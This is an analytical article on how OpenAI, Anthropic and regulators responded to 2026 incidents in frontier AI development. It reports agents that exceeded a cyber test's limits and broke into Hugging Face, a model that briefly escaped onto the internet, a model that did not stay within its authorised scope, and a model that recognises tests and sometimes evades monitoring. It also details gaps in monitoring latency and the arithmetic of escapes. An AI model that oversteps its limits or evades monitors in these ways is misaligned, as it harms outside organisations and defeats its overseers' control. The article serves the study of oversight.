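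OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

On 5 November OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated it Critical and released it only to vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity. Results like this are the best argument for releasing such a model, because defenders can fix flaws before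 attackers find them. But the safety of the release depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers and whether they can keep their accounts secure. So far, a Critical rating has limited who can use a model but has not by itself prevented its release.

### What changed after Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test went beyond the test's limits and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented this. But capability tests often run without such safeguards, so they need isolation and monitoring strong enough to replace them.

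OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | One workload at a time, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure research environments and extend monitoring after the incident | After two weeks |
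| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | To put stricter safety and security requirements in place | 28 August |
| Work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | The finding announced on 7 August | As OpenAI moved each workload to a secure environment |
| Training and testing of its most capable models | A model's brief escape onto the internet in September | 1 October |

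On 18 August, OpenAI announced both the two-week pause and the separate, longer hold on its largest run. The pause had already ended when OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. The company told Fortune that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety concerns.

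OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the new rules for research environments. Model-written code must run in a stronger sandbox, cut off from the internet and other internal networks, so that one breach isn't enough to let the model out. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all work related to cyber attacks. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and test workloads were still paused.

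Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest reinforcement-learning runs. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after the system first detected a problem.

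OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computation needed to run it. If a company monitored everything it ran on a fixed computing budget, about a sixth of that budget would go to monitoring. That is a large share, but much less than the company would lose by stopping the work altogether.

The new controls failed within weeks, when an internal research model exploited a configuration error during training in September and gained limited access to the internet. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates this to 2 September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives 20 September and reports that OpenAI halted training for 11 days, which fits its return to training on 1 October. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. It has also built a "control room" that can stop a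 research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. But staff may need an hour to decide whether to give that order, and the workload can keep running during that time unless the system pauses it automatically.

Training had already resumed when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Singh also reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

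Anthropic also suspended some work after finding that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a temporary halt to some of the tests that gave models internet access.

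Testing a model offline is safer, but it can underestimate what the model could do for a real attacker, who can look things up online. A developer could give the model saved copies of useful web pages, which is safer than live access, but it might still need information that wasn't saved. Companies should therefore allow a wider margin for error when they compare an offline score with a threshold.

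### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided not to. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is an alignment result. Dangerous capabilities don't seem to have been the reason, since OpenAI had already released one model with a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is less specific and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

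The decision shows why a company can't rely on capability thresholds alone. Two models with the same cyber score can present very different risks if one stays within its authority and the other doesn't. But alignment thresholds are harder to set, because the acceptable failure rate depends on how people will use the model. A model that exceeded its authority in one task out of 10,000 would do so 100 times a day if it handled a million tasks daily, and the damage would depend on what it had access to.

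OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Good alignment results for this model are harder to trust, because it shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and is sometimes better at evading monitoring. To justify releasing a successor to a model it has held back, a developer needs to show that the new model behaves better in situations it can't tell apart from real work.

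### A review at every stage

The November post describes three stages in a model's development and use, with a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI can use it too.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. Once a model goes into internal use, it can reach company code, Slack messages and more of the internet. Isolation then protects against less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, real-time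 monitoring and controls built into the system.

This is an improvement on testing a model only before its public release, because a bad result can now prevent even the company's own staff from using it. But the post is vague about who decides. According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and the board's committee may oversee them, so some models may move to the next stage without either body examining the case.

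### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI also wants to base these decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. Whoever wants to go ahead must argue that the system is acceptably safe and support each step with evidence, rather than list the tests it passed and leave others to work out whether those results show it is safe.

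On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes. A case for a training run might have three parts:

- **Alignment.** The training does not reward the model for misbehaving. Developers check the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit them, and track how often the model recognises a test, with a level at which they block the run.
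- **Containment.** The model couldn't get out if it tried. Developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes and every service the model can reach, and then close the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** Someone would notice and stop the model if it did get out. Developers keep records that nobody can alter, and a live system alerts staff and pauses the run.

A sandbox and a monitor can work together to limit undetected escapes. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at training tasks and tries to escape in one out of 10,000, or 100 times. If the sandbox stops 99% of these escape attempts, one would succeed on average. If the monitor catches 90% of successful escapes, the expected number of undetected escapes is 0.1.

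This assumes that the monitor is as good at catching successful escapes as failed ones, but an attempt clever enough to defeat the sandbox may also be unusually hard to detect. If the monitor catches only 20% of successful escapes, the expected number of undetected ones rises to 0.8, even though the monitor still catches about 90% of all attempts. A safety case therefore has to include evidence that the protections don't fail together. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found show that the 99% could be wrong as well.

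OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each level of capability. Engineers can test an aircraft part until it breaks and expect the next one to behave the same way, but a model changes throughout training, so a safety case based on one checkpoint can become outdated during the run it is meant to justify. There is also less agreement about what counts as good evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and argues that frontier developers' safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

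The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. An argument that a model is safe to train in a sealed cluster doesn't establish that it is safe to give the model access to employees' messages, so OpenAI needs a new argument at each later stage. OpenAI says in its November post that it has already introduced safety cases. Outsiders will be able to judge them only if OpenAI publishes them or shows them to evaluators, as it plans to do with Transluce for some of the documents.

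### Can companies be trusted to stop themselves?

The main criticism of these procedures is that the same company writes the rules, runs the tests, judges the results and profits from the release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

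Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI's power and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast. Business Today's summary adds that some employees fear executives could put commercial interests first, and that some want companies to stop training new models. Others think the problems can still be fixed. The sources are anonymous and may not be typical of the companies' staff, but they include people who know about models that no outsider has seen.

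In response to these concerns, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow or hold back a release even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security. It added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't automatically make it safe. One option under discussion is to stop releasing the most capable models. This would keep them from outside attackers, but the company would still face the risks of internal use, and outsiders would find it harder to learn what the models can do.

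OpenAI has now delayed training runs and a flagship model at considerable cost. These delays show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure, and they are better evidence of this than statements are. How often companies do give in is unclear, because outsiders rarely hear about warnings that executives overruled.

A second criticism is that companies change their thresholds as their models approach them. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were nearing or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI replies that the old framework no longer covers enough. It wants the new one to combine safeguards for training and release, and to reflect the capabilities of future models.

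There are good reasons to revise a framework. The existing one has thresholds for what a model can do but none for whether it stays within its authority, which was apparently the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. METR also found, when it compared company policies, that developers expected to update them as they learned more about the risks. But a company that is about to cross a threshold has the most to gain from moving it. It could reduce this conflict of interest by applying both the old and new rules to its next model and publishing both results, so that readers could see whether the new rules allowed anything the old ones would have stopped.

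Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival overtakes it. The argument against it is that a promise to stop matters most during a race. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each will pause only if it has a six-month lead. None of them will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. Anthropic is still willing to slow down in some cases, as it did when it suspended tests and delayed pre-training. But it made those decisions one at a time, so outsiders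 and competitors can't use them to predict what it will do next.

A shared rule would solve this problem better than separate promises. OpenAI says in *AI policy window* that it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and argue for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Such a rule would work only if each company could verify that the others had stopped, and nobody has yet agreed on which test result would trigger it.

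### What the accord and the audit laws add

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It has had some effect, because OpenAI counts its agreements with outside evaluators towards its commitments. The accord may also make it more embarrassing for a company to break its commitments. But OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and the evaluators' first assignments are narrow.

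State laws can be enforced, but they mostly hold companies to plans the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. From 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether developers follow their plans.

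An auditor with access to internal records could answer questions that outsiders can't. In Astra's case, these include whether all work that fell short of the new security requirements really stopped in August 2026, and whether executives followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

Such an audit would be most useful where a plan contains specific promises. An auditor can easily check whether a company paused a training run when a score exceeded a stated level, but would find it much harder to check whether the company "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Companies that expect an audit may therefore prefer vague commitments. They can also remove a commitment before the audit. If Anthropic continued a training run that its old policy would have required it to pause, an auditor applying its current policy could still find that it had complied in full.
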